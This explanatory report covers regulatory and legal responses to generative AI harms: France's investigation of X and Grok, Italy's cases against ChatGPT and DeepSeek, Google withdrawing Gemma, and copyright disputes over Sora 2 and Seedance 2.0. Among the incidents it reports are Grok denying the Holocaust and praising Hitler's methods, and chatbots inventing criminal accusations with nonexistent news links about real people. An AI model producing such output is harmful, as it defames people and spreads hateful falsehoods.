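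Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France, and two French human rights groups said they would file complaints. xAI should have anticipated the problem, because in May Grok had called itself "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jewish dead. The filter that xAI promised in July may have missed the November post because the post contained no slur or threat and read like a technical description of a building. xAI does not seem to have explained the failure publicly, so outsiders can't tell whether someone had changed Grok's instructions again.

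### The French criminal investigation

The Paris investigation began as a case about X's recommendation algorithm. Parquet de Paris (2025), a statement by the city's public prosecutor, traces it to reports from a member of parliament and a senior public official who suspected that someone was using the algorithm for foreign interference. The prosecutors then added Grok's output to the investigation in stages.

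| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 January 2025 | The prosecutors receive the two reports about the algorithm |
| 9 July 2025 | They ask the gendarmerie to investigate suspected tampering with a data system and fraudulent extraction of data |
| November 2025 | They add Grok's Holocaust denial |
| 2 January 2026 | They add the sexual deepfakes, after two members of parliament report them |
| 3 February 2026 | Gendarmes search X's French office, and the prosecutors summon Musk and former chief executive Linda Yaccarino |
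| 20 April 2026 | Musk and Yaccarino stay away from their voluntary interviews |
| 6 May 2026 | The prosecutors open a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge |

In its statement on the search, Parquet de Paris (2026) called its approach constructive and said it wanted X to comply with French law. The interviews were meant to let the executives explain what they would change. France was therefore seeking something like the compliance commitments that Indonesia and Malaysia had obtained, but under threat of criminal charges instead of a block. That threat matters mainly to individuals, because the fine would be negligible for a company of X's size. The maximum penalty for the deepfake offence is two years in prison and €60,000, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*.

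In May, the Paris prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings under formal investigation (Parquet de Paris, 2026). This status can lead to a trial but is not a finding of guilt. If the suspects ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). The suspected offences include complicity in possessing and distributing CSAM, publishing AI-made sexual images of people without their consent, and denial of crimes against humanity "facilitated" by Grok.

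The judges do not appear to have announced a decision by early December. In *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, Noude (2026) reports that in late August Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling, in a forthcoming book, for formal proceedings against Musk.

The prosecutors will have to connect particular people to what Grok produced. That looks difficult in the case of Yaccarino, who was chief executive from May 2023 to July 2025, according to PBS. She left before the French Holocaust post and the surge of sexualised images, so the older suspicions about the algorithm apply more to her. Musk was in charge throughout, but he can say that no human chose Grok's words. The prosecutors' best answer may be that the company left the Auschwitz post online for at least two days, while a million people saw it.

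### The suspicion about X's value

On 17 March the prosecutors wrote to the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. They suggested that someone might have deliberately provoked the deepfake controversy to inflate the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing planned for June. Le Monde reported that the prosecutors saw several of Musk's posts from the height of the scandal as encouragement to make deepfakes. CP24's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* (2026) adds that average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than on the same days in December.

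The public evidence for this theory is thin so far. It shows that Musk enjoyed the attention and that Grok gained users, but both would also be true if he had simply found the pictures funny. The scandal also led to national blocks and several investigations, which are bad publicity for a listing. Internal messages about the listing could make the theory much stronger, but the prosecutors have not published any.

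### Whether the case is political

Musk called the investigation "politically motivated" in July 2025, when it concerned only the algorithm. X called the February search "politicized" and "abusive", according to *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (Turki, 2026). The US Justice Department took a similar view in April and refused to help. In its letter, the department objected to France using criminal law to regulate "a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions". The Paris prosecutors told Reuters that they had no knowledge of the letter and that the French constitution guarantees an independent judiciary (CP24, 2026).

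X's complaint is strongest on the algorithm, because a politician made one of the original reports and the subject was political influence. Brousse's book doesn't help the prosecutors, since it argues publicly for a step that the judges still have to decide. The complaint is much weaker on the deepfakes, because authorities in many countries, including several American states, have also pursued them.

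The American refusal makes it harder for the judges to get evidence and to bring Musk to Paris. French police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, when he landed near Paris in 2024. Lawfare saw no real chance of the same happening to Musk, because Durov is a French citizen while Musk is American and has the US government's support.

### Speech that American law protects

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from punishing most speech for its viewpoint, even when the speech is hateful or false. The narrow exceptions include incitement to imminent violence and defamation, but a politician who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Holocaust denial and calling a prime minister a traitor are therefore normally legal in the United States. Even Grok's praise for Hitler's methods would probably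 not count as incitement, because it did not call for immediate violence.

The law is less settled on whether chatbot text has the same protection. xAI could argue that Grok's instructions express the company's own editorial choices. But this would undercut its usual defence that the user is responsible for what Grok makes, because a company can't easily claim the output as its own speech in one court while denying responsibility for it in another.

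The Justice Department's objection also covers only part of the French case, because American law bans publishing the worst of the pictures too.

xAI could easily comply with both French and American law on Holocaust denial by making Grok refuse to deny the Holocaust anywhere in the world. The First Amendment restricts governments and doesn't oblige xAI to publish anything, and the refusal wouldn't conflict with xAI's advertising of Grok as "truth-seeking". Hiding Grok's denial posts only in France would be less reliable, because X would have to recognise each one before French users saw it.

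The same approach would work badly for Turkey's law on insults, because Grok would no longer write jokes about Erdogan for Americans and Germans. The company would do better to restrict the posts only in Turkey, as the Ankara court's order did. Or it could refuse and risk the complete block the Turkish minister had threatened.

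## False statements about real people from ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemma

Chatbots sometimes invent facts about real people, including crimes they never committed. Such errors were one reason Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI withdrew the chatbot from Italy for about four weeks. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million over other matters, but a court annulled the fine in March 2026. Italy's competition authority has since obtained binding promises from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to warn users about false output. In the United States, Google removed its Gemma model from one website after a senator complained about an invented accusation, though the model remained available elsewhere.

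### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The case began on 20 March 2023, when a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. The bug may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details, including those of 440 people in Italy. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, read about it in the press and examined the whole service. On 30 March it issued an emergency order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

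Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out the grounds: OpenAI had not properly told people that it was using their data, had no evident legal basis for training its models on that data, and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT also gave out false information about people. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors promptly, which is much harder to do with a chatbot than with a customer file.

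OpenAI stopped offering ChatGPT in Italy, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend its order if OpenAI met a list of conditions, most of them by the end of the month. According to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), one condition was that people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, could have false information it produced about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible.

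ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, as Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI had expanded its privacy notice, added an age question at sign-up and given Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. People could also ask it to erase information they considered inaccurate, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. But OpenAI had no working method for correcting such information. It told the Garante that it was still researching the problem and that people could send requests by email or through the form. The Garante accepted this for the time being and continued its investigation.

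### The fine and its annulment

The Garante fined OpenAI on 2 November 2024. None of the money was for false statements.

| Breach found by the Garante | Share of the fine |
|---|---|
| No proven legal basis for training, poor privacy information and no age checks | €9 million |
| Failure to run the public information campaign that the Garante had ordered | €5.68 million |
| Failure to report the March 2023 leak to the Garante | €320,000 |
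| False statements about people | None; the Garante sent this question to Ireland |

On 15 February 2024 OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became its recognised base in the EU, which made Ireland's Data Protection Commission the lead regulator. The Garante considered the false statements a breach that was still going on at that date, so it passed that part of the case to the Irish regulator. It kept the breaches it regarded as already complete.

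The court in Rome rejected this division on 18 March 2026. Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should have transferred the whole case, because it had not yet reached a final decision when Ireland took over. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators. She also objected that if the right to decide a case depended on whether a breach was complete or continuing, someone would have to examine the breach before knowing who was allowed to examine it.

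The judge did not consider OpenAI's nine other objections, and the court did not clear OpenAI of breaking the GDPR. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision. But the article is right that the annulment matters beyond Italy, since, according to its title, there has been one European fine over generative AI and "Zero Survivors".

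The emergency order of 2023 changed the product more than the fine did. OpenAI confirmed at a hearing that people who did not use ChatGPT had no way to object to the use of their data until the Garante intervened. OpenAI gave them a way to object within a month because it risked losing a national market, and that change did not depend on whether the courts upheld the fine.

### Why a false claim can't be deleted like a record

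OpenAI told the Garante that its model is not a database. The model consists of numbers that the software uses to predict the next word. If a user asks what crimes a local councillor has committed, and the councillor has never been in court, the model may still produce the sort of answer that usually follows such a question, with a charge, a date and the name of a newspaper. This can happen because the training data contains thousands of articles about politicians on trial but very little about this one. Each word is plausible after the words before it, but nothing compares the finished sentence with a court record unless the developer has added a separate check.

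A developer cannot delete a false claim from a model the way an editor could delete an article from a newspaper's archive, because the model has no separate entry for the claim. The parameters that produce the false sentence also help produce many other sentences, most of them harmless. The claim may never have appeared in the training data, in which case there is no source to remove.

Developers use several indirect measures instead. OpenAI described the first three below to the Garante, and DeepSeek relies on the fourth.

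| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The developer trains the model towards the correct answer | The error may return when someone asks in a different way |
| Output filter | A program stops information about the person from appearing in replies | It can hide true information too |
| Removal from future training data | The next model does not learn from the person's data | The current model stays the same, and the next one can still invent things |
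| Looking up sources | The model consults documents before it answers | The documents may be wrong, or the model may misreport them |

OpenAI said that it tries further training when someone reports an error, and uses a filter if that doesn't work. The filter is probably more reliable for the person concerned, because it acts on every reply and doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

### What a filter on a name costs

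The simplest filter blocks any reply that contains a person's name, including replies that are true. That may be worthwhile for a private citizen whom a chatbot keeps describing as a criminal, but blocking a senator's name would prevent voters from using the chatbot to learn about her votes. The filter would also block replies about other people with the same name, and a lawyer or an author could lose business as a result.

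The filter would still miss replies that identify someone without naming them, for example as the mayor of a particular town. It also does not help anyone who has not complained.

A developer could narrow the filter to block only replies that connect the name with a crime. But a politician with a real conviction would also want such a filter, so the developer would have to find out which accusations are true. A person can do that for one complaint, but not for every name in a model's output. OpenAI said it weighs erasure requests against other people's rights. It also said it had trained its models to refuse questions about private and sensitive information except where they concern public figures. Both policies leave politicians more exposed to false claims, which is a reasonable tradeoff for being able to ask about them.

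It is also debatable whether a filter satisfies the GDPR. The Garante had accepted erasure where correction was impossible, and a ChatGPT user cannot tell whether OpenAI has erased a claim or only hidden it. But the model behind the filter can still produce the claim, and another product built on that model may have no filter. OpenAI argued that personal data should count as "dematerialised" once the company has broken it into small units for training. That argument might support OpenAI's position on what the model stores, but it does not apply to a finished reply, because a sentence accusing a named person of fraud is information about that person however the software produced it.

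### DeepSeek's promises

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, took a different approach. It objected that DeepSeek told users too little about the risk of hallucinations, the usual term for false or invented output. Its case therefore protects people who read DeepSeek's answers, and helps those falsely accused in them only if readers become more sceptical.

DeepSeek displayed a notice in English that its answers were "for reference only", even to people who wrote in Italian. Italy's competition authority (AGCM) opened a case on 2 April 2025 and announced it in June. DeepSeek replied, correctly, that no company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations, and offered to change its service. AGCM (2025) accepted the offer on 16 December and made it binding, without deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after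 commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) reported the decision when it became public on 5 January.

| What DeepSeek promised | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| A permanent warning in Italian below the chat box and on the sign-up page | Yes, by opening the site |
| An extra warning inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance | Yes, by asking such questions |
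| Terms of use in Italian, shown automatically to users in Italy | Yes |
| Fewer hallucinations, through better training data, further training and access to current sources | Hardly, because DeepSeek set no target |

DeepSeek had 90 days from the decision, until mid-March 2026, to carry all this out, and 120 days from receiving the decision to report back. The promises have no end date. If DeepSeek breaks them, the authority can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and after repeated breaches it can suspend the company's business for up to 30 days. The authority can also reopen the case if DeepSeek gave it incomplete or misleading information.

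These terms are far more precise than the assurances that X and xAI gave to governments in Asia, and the AGCM published them, so an outsider in Italy could quickly test most of them. On 30 April 2026 the authority announced in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) that the permanent warnings were in place. It had closed similar cases against the French developer Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI, also in return for commitments. It did not explain in the announcement how it had checked the companies' work.

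The fourth promise would do the most for people whom a chatbot might defame, but it is the weakest, because a company can always say that it has improved its training data. The AGCM could have asked DeepSeek to test its model on the same questions before and after the changes, including some about named people with no criminal record, and to publish both error rates. Instead, the authority treated the technical work as a welcome extra because it thought the warnings alone were enough to settle the case. That was a fair judgment on the narrow charge of failing to inform users.

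Enforcement could be difficult. DeepSeek told the authority that it has no offices outside China, and it had withdrawn its app from Italian app stores in January 2025. But its cooperation suggests that it did not intend to ignore Italy. It took part in the proceedings, revised its offer twice and agreed to translate its terms, which the authority described as DeepSeek's first adaptation of its site for any country.

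Another Italian regulator, the communications authority AGCom, argued that the case belonged to it because DeepSeek works like a search engine and so falls under the EU's Digital Services Act. The AGCM replied that DeepSeek searches the web only when a user switches that function on and the question requires it. As GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* notes, AGCom reserved the right to bring its own case.

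### Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio

Gemma is a family of Google models that people can download. Google also offered it in AI Studio, a website for developers. In late October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, questioned a Google representative at a Senate hearing about false allegations that Gemma had generated against her and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. She then found that Gemma also answered a question about her with an invented accusation of sexual assault. The answer included links to news articles that did not exist, according to Fortune's *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (2025).

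She published a letter to Google's chief executive on Friday 31 October. Within hours, Google announced that it was taking Gemma off AI Studio, according to Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*. The company said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, which was not its intended use. Developers could still send requests to the model from their own software through Google's API, according to Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio after Senator Accuses Model*.

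Google's explanation is partly fair. A small model meant to be built into other software may contain little information about individual politicians, and a developer can add sources and checks before offering it to the public. But if the developer left these out, its customers would see the same false statements, perhaps under another brand name and with no mention of Gemma.

Google has even less control over downloaded copies. Someone who has the weights can run Gemma on their own computer, where Google cannot see the questions, filter the answers or install a correction. Google could publish a better version, but nobody would have to use it. Closing Gemma's page in AI Studio did not affect these copies.

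The same limit applies to DeepSeek, which also releases its models openly. The warning it promised Italy appears on DeepSeek's site, so a company that runs a downloaded DeepSeek model on its own website would have to add a warning itself.

| Where someone uses the model | What the developer can still do about a false claim |
|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | Warn users, filter replies, retrain or withdraw the model |
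| Another company's product, through the developer's API | Filter replies, replace the model or cut off access |
| A downloaded copy | Publish a corrected version and ask people to switch |

Google withdrew the product within an afternoon, which few other people could have got it to do, but Blackburn was not satisfied. On 21 November she wrote again to complain that the company had not meaningfully answered her, according to *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025).

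### Warnings and notice in a defamation claim

Outlook Business reports that Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio after Starbuck filed a related defamation suit. Apart from the dispute over whether Section 230 protects AI developers, it is likely to matter in cases like his whether the company warned users that the output might be false and whether anyone had told the company about the particular falsehood.

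A general warning to check a chatbot's answers does not identify which sentence is false, and a detailed accusation with links to newspapers looks as if someone has already checked it. Developers can still argue that nobody should take a chatbot's claim as fact when such a warning appears beside it, and OpenAI pointed out to the Garante that ChatGPT had displayed warnings since its launch. A group of European data protection regulators concluded in May 2024 that users are likely to believe ChatGPT's answers whether or not they are accurate. In their view, OpenAI should warn people, but a warning does not release it from the GDPR's duty of accuracy. The Hamburg court went further in Campact's case against xAI, where the chatbot's description of its statements as fact-based counted against the company.

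Notice matters especially for American politicians, whose defamation claims depend on what the speaker knew. Until Blackburn's letter, Google could say that none of its employees had seen the accusation. If a Google service repeated the accusation months later, her case would be considerably stronger. A court might treat the earlier hearing, where Google learned that Gemma had invented other allegations, as a warning about the model in general, or it might require knowledge of the exact statement.

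Relying on notice works badly when people don't know that a chatbot has produced false statements about them. The victim of a false newspaper story will probably hear of it because the story is public, but a false answer in a private chat may be seen only by an employer checking a job applicant, who never learns why they didn't get an offer. OpenAI told the Garante that it had received no complaints or requests about people's data rights between ChatGPT's launch and March 2023, and inferred that users had suffered no harm. The lack of complaints is weak evidence even about users, and the inference ignores people who didn't use ChatGPT but appeared in its answers to others.

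## Copyright and likeness in Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0

OpenAI's Sora 2 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 generate short videos from written requests. Sora 2 launched in September 2025 and Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and users soon filled social media with videos of famous characters and real people. Three days after Sora 2 launched, OpenAI promised rights holders more control, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards within about a week of Seedance 2.0's launch. Whether either company broke copyright law is still unsettled. A Munich court has held OpenAI liable for song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced, but OpenAI has appealed, and the main American suit over generated characters has produced no ruling on infringement.

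### Sora 2's rule on characters

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with an app that had a TikTok-like feed of short videos. Rights holders who did not want their characters in those videos had to opt out. *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* (Jackson, 2025) reports that OpenAI would not accept blanket requests covering all of a studio's or artist's works. Rights holders had to flag individual videos or ask OpenAI to block specific characters, according to Harvard Law School's *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025). A large studio could pay someone to work through its catalogue, but the opt-out did not protect an illustrator who had never heard of the app.

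By contrast, Sora was supposed to use a living person's likeness only if that person had opted in. OpenAI could therefore make permission the default, but it had chosen not to do so for characters.

The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, objected that OpenAI, not rights holders, was responsible for preventing infringement. On 3 October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders "more granular control" over their characters, as Cartoon Brew reported. He compared the new system to the opt-in rule for likenesses. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* calls this a switch to opt-in, while Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces sweeping new copyright rule for Sora 2* describes it as letting creators opt out. Altman's comparison fits opt-in better, but he did not clearly promise to block every character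 until its owner agreed.

The gaming site Gamereactor says that Sora 2 protected Western characters at launch but not Japanese ones such as Pokémon. That can't be entirely right, because the Harvard article describes a Sora video that put Ronald McDonald into an episode of *Love Is Blind*. If it is even partly right, OpenAI already had a working filter and had chosen whose characters it would protect.

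Japan's government asked OpenAI that October not to infringe copyright in anime and manga. Later that month CODA, an anti-piracy group of Japanese publishers and studios, asked the company to stop training on its members' works without permission. CODA argued that Japanese law generally requires prior permission, so a company can't escape liability by letting owners object afterwards. CODA's case was probably stronger on the videos than on the training, because Japanese law gives developers unusually wide freedom to train on copyrighted works.

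### Martin Luther King Jr. and the actors

Sora's opt-in rule for likenesses did not protect historical figures. Michigan Public (2025) reported that users made realistic videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and making racist remarks. OpenAI blocked videos of him on 16 October, but only after his estate asked, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*.

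Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reports that OpenAI saw "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but thought that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. OpenAI invited other estates to ask for the same treatment, which meant adopting an opt-out policy for dead people two weeks after moving away from one for cartoon characters.

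With living actors, the opt-in rule had failed. Sora had generated Bryan Cranston's voice and face without his consent. On 20 October, OpenAI expressed regret in a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies, and said it had strengthened its safeguards. It also promised to respond quickly to complaints and supported the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would create a federal right over digital replicas of a person.

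### The end of Sora

OpenAI's dispute with Hollywood over Sora led to a temporary partnership with Disney, which agreed to license more than 200 characters for AI videos and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI would have paid for the licence entirely in stock warrants (rights to buy shares).

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced it was closing Sora. The Disney deal also ended, and no money was exchanged, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The app and website were due to close on 26 April and the API on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

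Copyright does not seem to have been the main reason. OpenAI told Engadget that demand for computing power was growing and that the Sora team would focus on research for robotics. Downloads had also fallen 45% by January. The stricter rules may have contributed to the decline by making the app less fun, but novelty apps often lose users quickly.

### Seedance 2.0 and the studios

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, released Seedance 2.0 in the second week of February 2026. Users shared videos of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob, and of the actors Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. Disney and Paramount sent cease-and-desist letters within days, and Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony followed. Disney called the tool a "virtual smash-and-grab" of its property.

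Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026) reported that ByteDance was promising better safeguards by 16 February. The company said it was working to prevent unauthorised use of intellectual property and likenesses "by users", but its spokesperson declined to give details, according to ChannelNews' *Tiktok Owner Bytedance Faces Hollywood Backlash Over AI Videos*. The newsletter AI Musicpreneur reports that ByteDance also switched off image uploads. That would have made it harder to animate a photograph of a real person, but users could still have typed a character's name.

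On 20 February the MPA sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter of its own, the first it had sent to a major AI company. The MPA wanted "far more than general statements", according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). In response to ByteDance's remark about users, the MPA argued that infringement was a feature of the product because ByteDance had trained the model on the studios' films without permission and released it without safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026).

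ByteDance had planned to release Seedance 2.0 worldwide in mid-March. It suspended the release while its lawyers looked for legal problems and its engineers added protections, according to a report by The Information that Coinlive relayed. The suspension probably helped the studios more than the February promise did, because it kept the tool out of most markets in the meantime.

In August ByteDance and the MPA signed a memorandum of understanding. It covers Seedance and the image generator Seedream, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). Begeek's *ByteDance apaise Hollywood dans la bataille autour de l’IA générative* (2026) adds that it extends to AI tools in TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina. The studios do not appear to have sued ByteDance over Seedance.

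### Decisions about the default

These were mostly product decisions, not failures of testing. A tester can quickly find out whether a model will draw a famous character by typing the character's name. OpenAI evidently knew that Sora 2 would, because it told studios and talent agencies about the opt-out before people used the app. Altman wrote that the company had "spent a lot of time discussing this before launch", and its general counsel, Che Chang, described a "thoughtful, deliberative process" that included consulting rights holders. OpenAI published safety test results for Sora 2, but test results could not settle whether rights holders such as Disney had to opt out or OpenAI had to get their permission first.

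There is a reasonable case for an opt-out policy. Some owners like fan videos, and a developer can't easily find the owner of every minor character to ask permission. Websites that host users' uploads already work in a similar way, because American copyright law protects them if they remove infringing material when its owner complains. But that protection covers material users upload, and OpenAI wanted similar treatment for videos its own model made. Its refusal of blanket requests is also hard to defend, since one list from Disney would have been easier for both sides.

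Less is known about ByteDance's reasoning. ByteDance promised to strengthen "current safeguards", which implies that Seedance had some at launch. Either those safeguards did not cover very well-known characters, or ByteDance had not tested them with the most obvious requests.

Cranston's case is different because OpenAI had already decided that living people must opt in, and Sora generated his likeness even though he hadn't. More testing with the names and descriptions of well-known actors might have caught the problem.

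### Who makes the copy

Suppose a user asks for a video of Darth Vader shopping for groceries. Under American law, whoever makes an infringing copy is directly liable, and someone who helps may be liable for contributory infringement. A developer will say that the user made the copy and that the model is only equipment, like a video recorder. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for what people taped on its Betamax recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* compares generative AI with that case, which Disney and Universal also brought.

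The comparison with video recorders is weaker than it seems. A model can draw Darth Vader only because its developer trained it on pictures of him, whereas video recorders came without films. Users also supply very little of the result. In a suit against the Chinese company MiniMax, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. allege that its video generator added costumes, accessories and backgrounds that users had not requested.

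Fair use is the companies' other main defence. American law allows some unlicensed copying, depending on its purpose, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Accuses Disney of Trying ‘Have It Both Ways’ with AI* (2025) reports that Midjourney, an image generator that Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, argues that fair use protects AI training. Even if training is protected, a particular picture could still infringe. For example, a parody of Darth Vader has a much better claim to fair use than a direct copy on a poster.

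Suits over output are slower than suits over training. Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* explains that the studios may have to argue about each picture separately. By contrast, authors who accused Anthropic of downloading their books from pirate libraries could bring their claims together, and the prospect of damages above $1 trillion led the company to settle for $1.5 billion.

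### Rulings on infringing output

| Case | What the court decided | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| GEMA v. OpenAI, Munich, November 2025 | OpenAI infringed copyright in song lyrics, both in its models and in ChatGPT's answers | OpenAI has appealed |
| GEMA v. Suno, Munich, July 2026 | Suno infringed copyright in songs, both in its music model and in the output | Not final |
| Disney and others v. MiniMax, United States | The studios' claims about training and output can go ahead | Before trial |
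| Disney and others v. Midjourney, California | Nothing yet on infringement or fair use | The sides are exchanging evidence |

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced largely word for word. A Munich court found that two of OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that memorising a text in this way counts as copying it, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI*. It also held OpenAI, not the users who had asked for the lyrics, responsible for the answers. The court ordered OpenAI to stop, disclose information and pay damages, as Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports.

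According to the law firm MME (2026), the court ruled against GEMA on one point. ChatGPT had sometimes garbled the lyrics, but the court did not think these errors seriously harmed the people ChatGPT named as authors.

The finding about memorisation is the more contested part of the ruling. The legal blog TechnoLlama found parts of the reasoning unconvincing. A week earlier, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London had decided that an image model that does not store its training images is not an infringing copy. The facts differed, since ChatGPT could recite the lyrics. The finding about output is easier to accept, because anyone could compare ChatGPT's answer with the song. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The EU's top court is considering related questions in a case from Hungary.

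According to CMS, the same Munich court ruled that Suno had infringed copyright by storing protected songs in its model and supplying them to users, and that Suno had obtained some of the songs by copying them from streaming services.

In the MiniMax case, the judge only had to decide whether the studios' allegations were plausible. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), samples made by the studios' lawyers were enough to show that the generator "readily produces infringing images when prompted". MiniMax had also used the studios' characters in advertisements with the slogan "Hollywood studio in your pocket", which the judge considered enough for a claim that the company had encouraged users to infringe.

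Advertising has mattered more since March 2026, when the Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement in *Cox v. Sony*. Citing that decision, Midjourney asked the California court in July to reject the studios' contributory infringement claim, after OpenAI succeeded with a similar argument, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026). The studios reply that companies that intentionally promote infringement are still liable, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. Midjourney's motion was still undecided in mid-October, and even if it succeeds, the claim that Midjourney itself made the copies would remain.

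The parties have also disputed what evidence each must disclose. In June the court refused to make Disney reveal the prompts it had tried that did not produce the pictures in its complaint, according to *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026). Those prompts could have shown whether Midjourney copies characters readily or only after many attempts. On 29 September the court approved a plan under which Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers all the images and videos it used to train five generations of its image model and its video model. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) adds that a named person must swear that nothing is missing.

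### Rights in a face

No US federal law gives people a general right over their likeness. Many states have a right of publicity, which lets a person stop others from exploiting their name or face commercially, but the states disagree on whether it survives death. Martin Luther King Jr.'s heirs are in a strong position because Georgia's highest court held in 1982 that his right of publicity had passed to them, in a ruling against a company selling plastic busts of him.

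A video of King is harder to judge than a bust, because the user who generates a clip of him stealing groceries may be selling nothing, and American law gives wide protection to satire and fiction about historical figures. A family also usually can't sue for defamation of someone who has died. The estate could argue that OpenAI was exploiting King's face to attract people to its app, but OpenAI backed down before any court had to decide.

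### Large rights holders and private victims

| Complaint | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Studios, about characters in Sora 2 | OpenAI promised them more control | 3 days after launch |
| King's estate, about Sora 2 | OpenAI blocked videos of him | 16 days after launch |
| Disney and Paramount, about Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance promised stronger safeguards | About a week after launch |
| Copyright reports about 25 nude images on X | X removed all of them | 13 to 25 hours after the report |
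| Nudity reports about 25 such images on X | None | None within 21 days |

The last two rows come from *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an audit of X that Fontana and colleagues cite. It was run before Grok could edit photographs on X. The researchers used AI to create nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and checked that the faces matched no real person. They posted the pictures 50 times from ten new accounts. Posing as the women, they reported half the posts for copyright infringement and half under X's rule against non-consensual nudity.

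X temporarily suspended all five accounts that the researchers had reported for copyright infringement. The other five received neither a penalty nor a message, although X's rules required it to suspend them permanently.

The experiment has some weaknesses. X handled the copyright reports in batches, removing all the pictures of one woman within minutes, so the 25 removals amount to about five separate decisions. The nudity form required official identification, which invented women do not have, though X never asked for it. Hardly anyone saw the posts, and X might have acted faster on a picture that was spreading. Still, these weaknesses do not easily explain why X removed 25 pictures reported for copyright and none reported for nudity.

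Li attributes this to legal pressure. Platforms now face some legal pressure over reports of nudity too, because those that break the Take It Down Act's removal rules face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026).

Copyright is a poor substitute for such a law. The photographer owns the copyright, so a woman can use it to remove a selfie but usually not a picture someone else took. X also passes the complainant's name and address to the person who posted the image, who may be the person she is afraid of. Other websites are slower than X was. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that hosts removed only 4% of reported pages within 48 hours.

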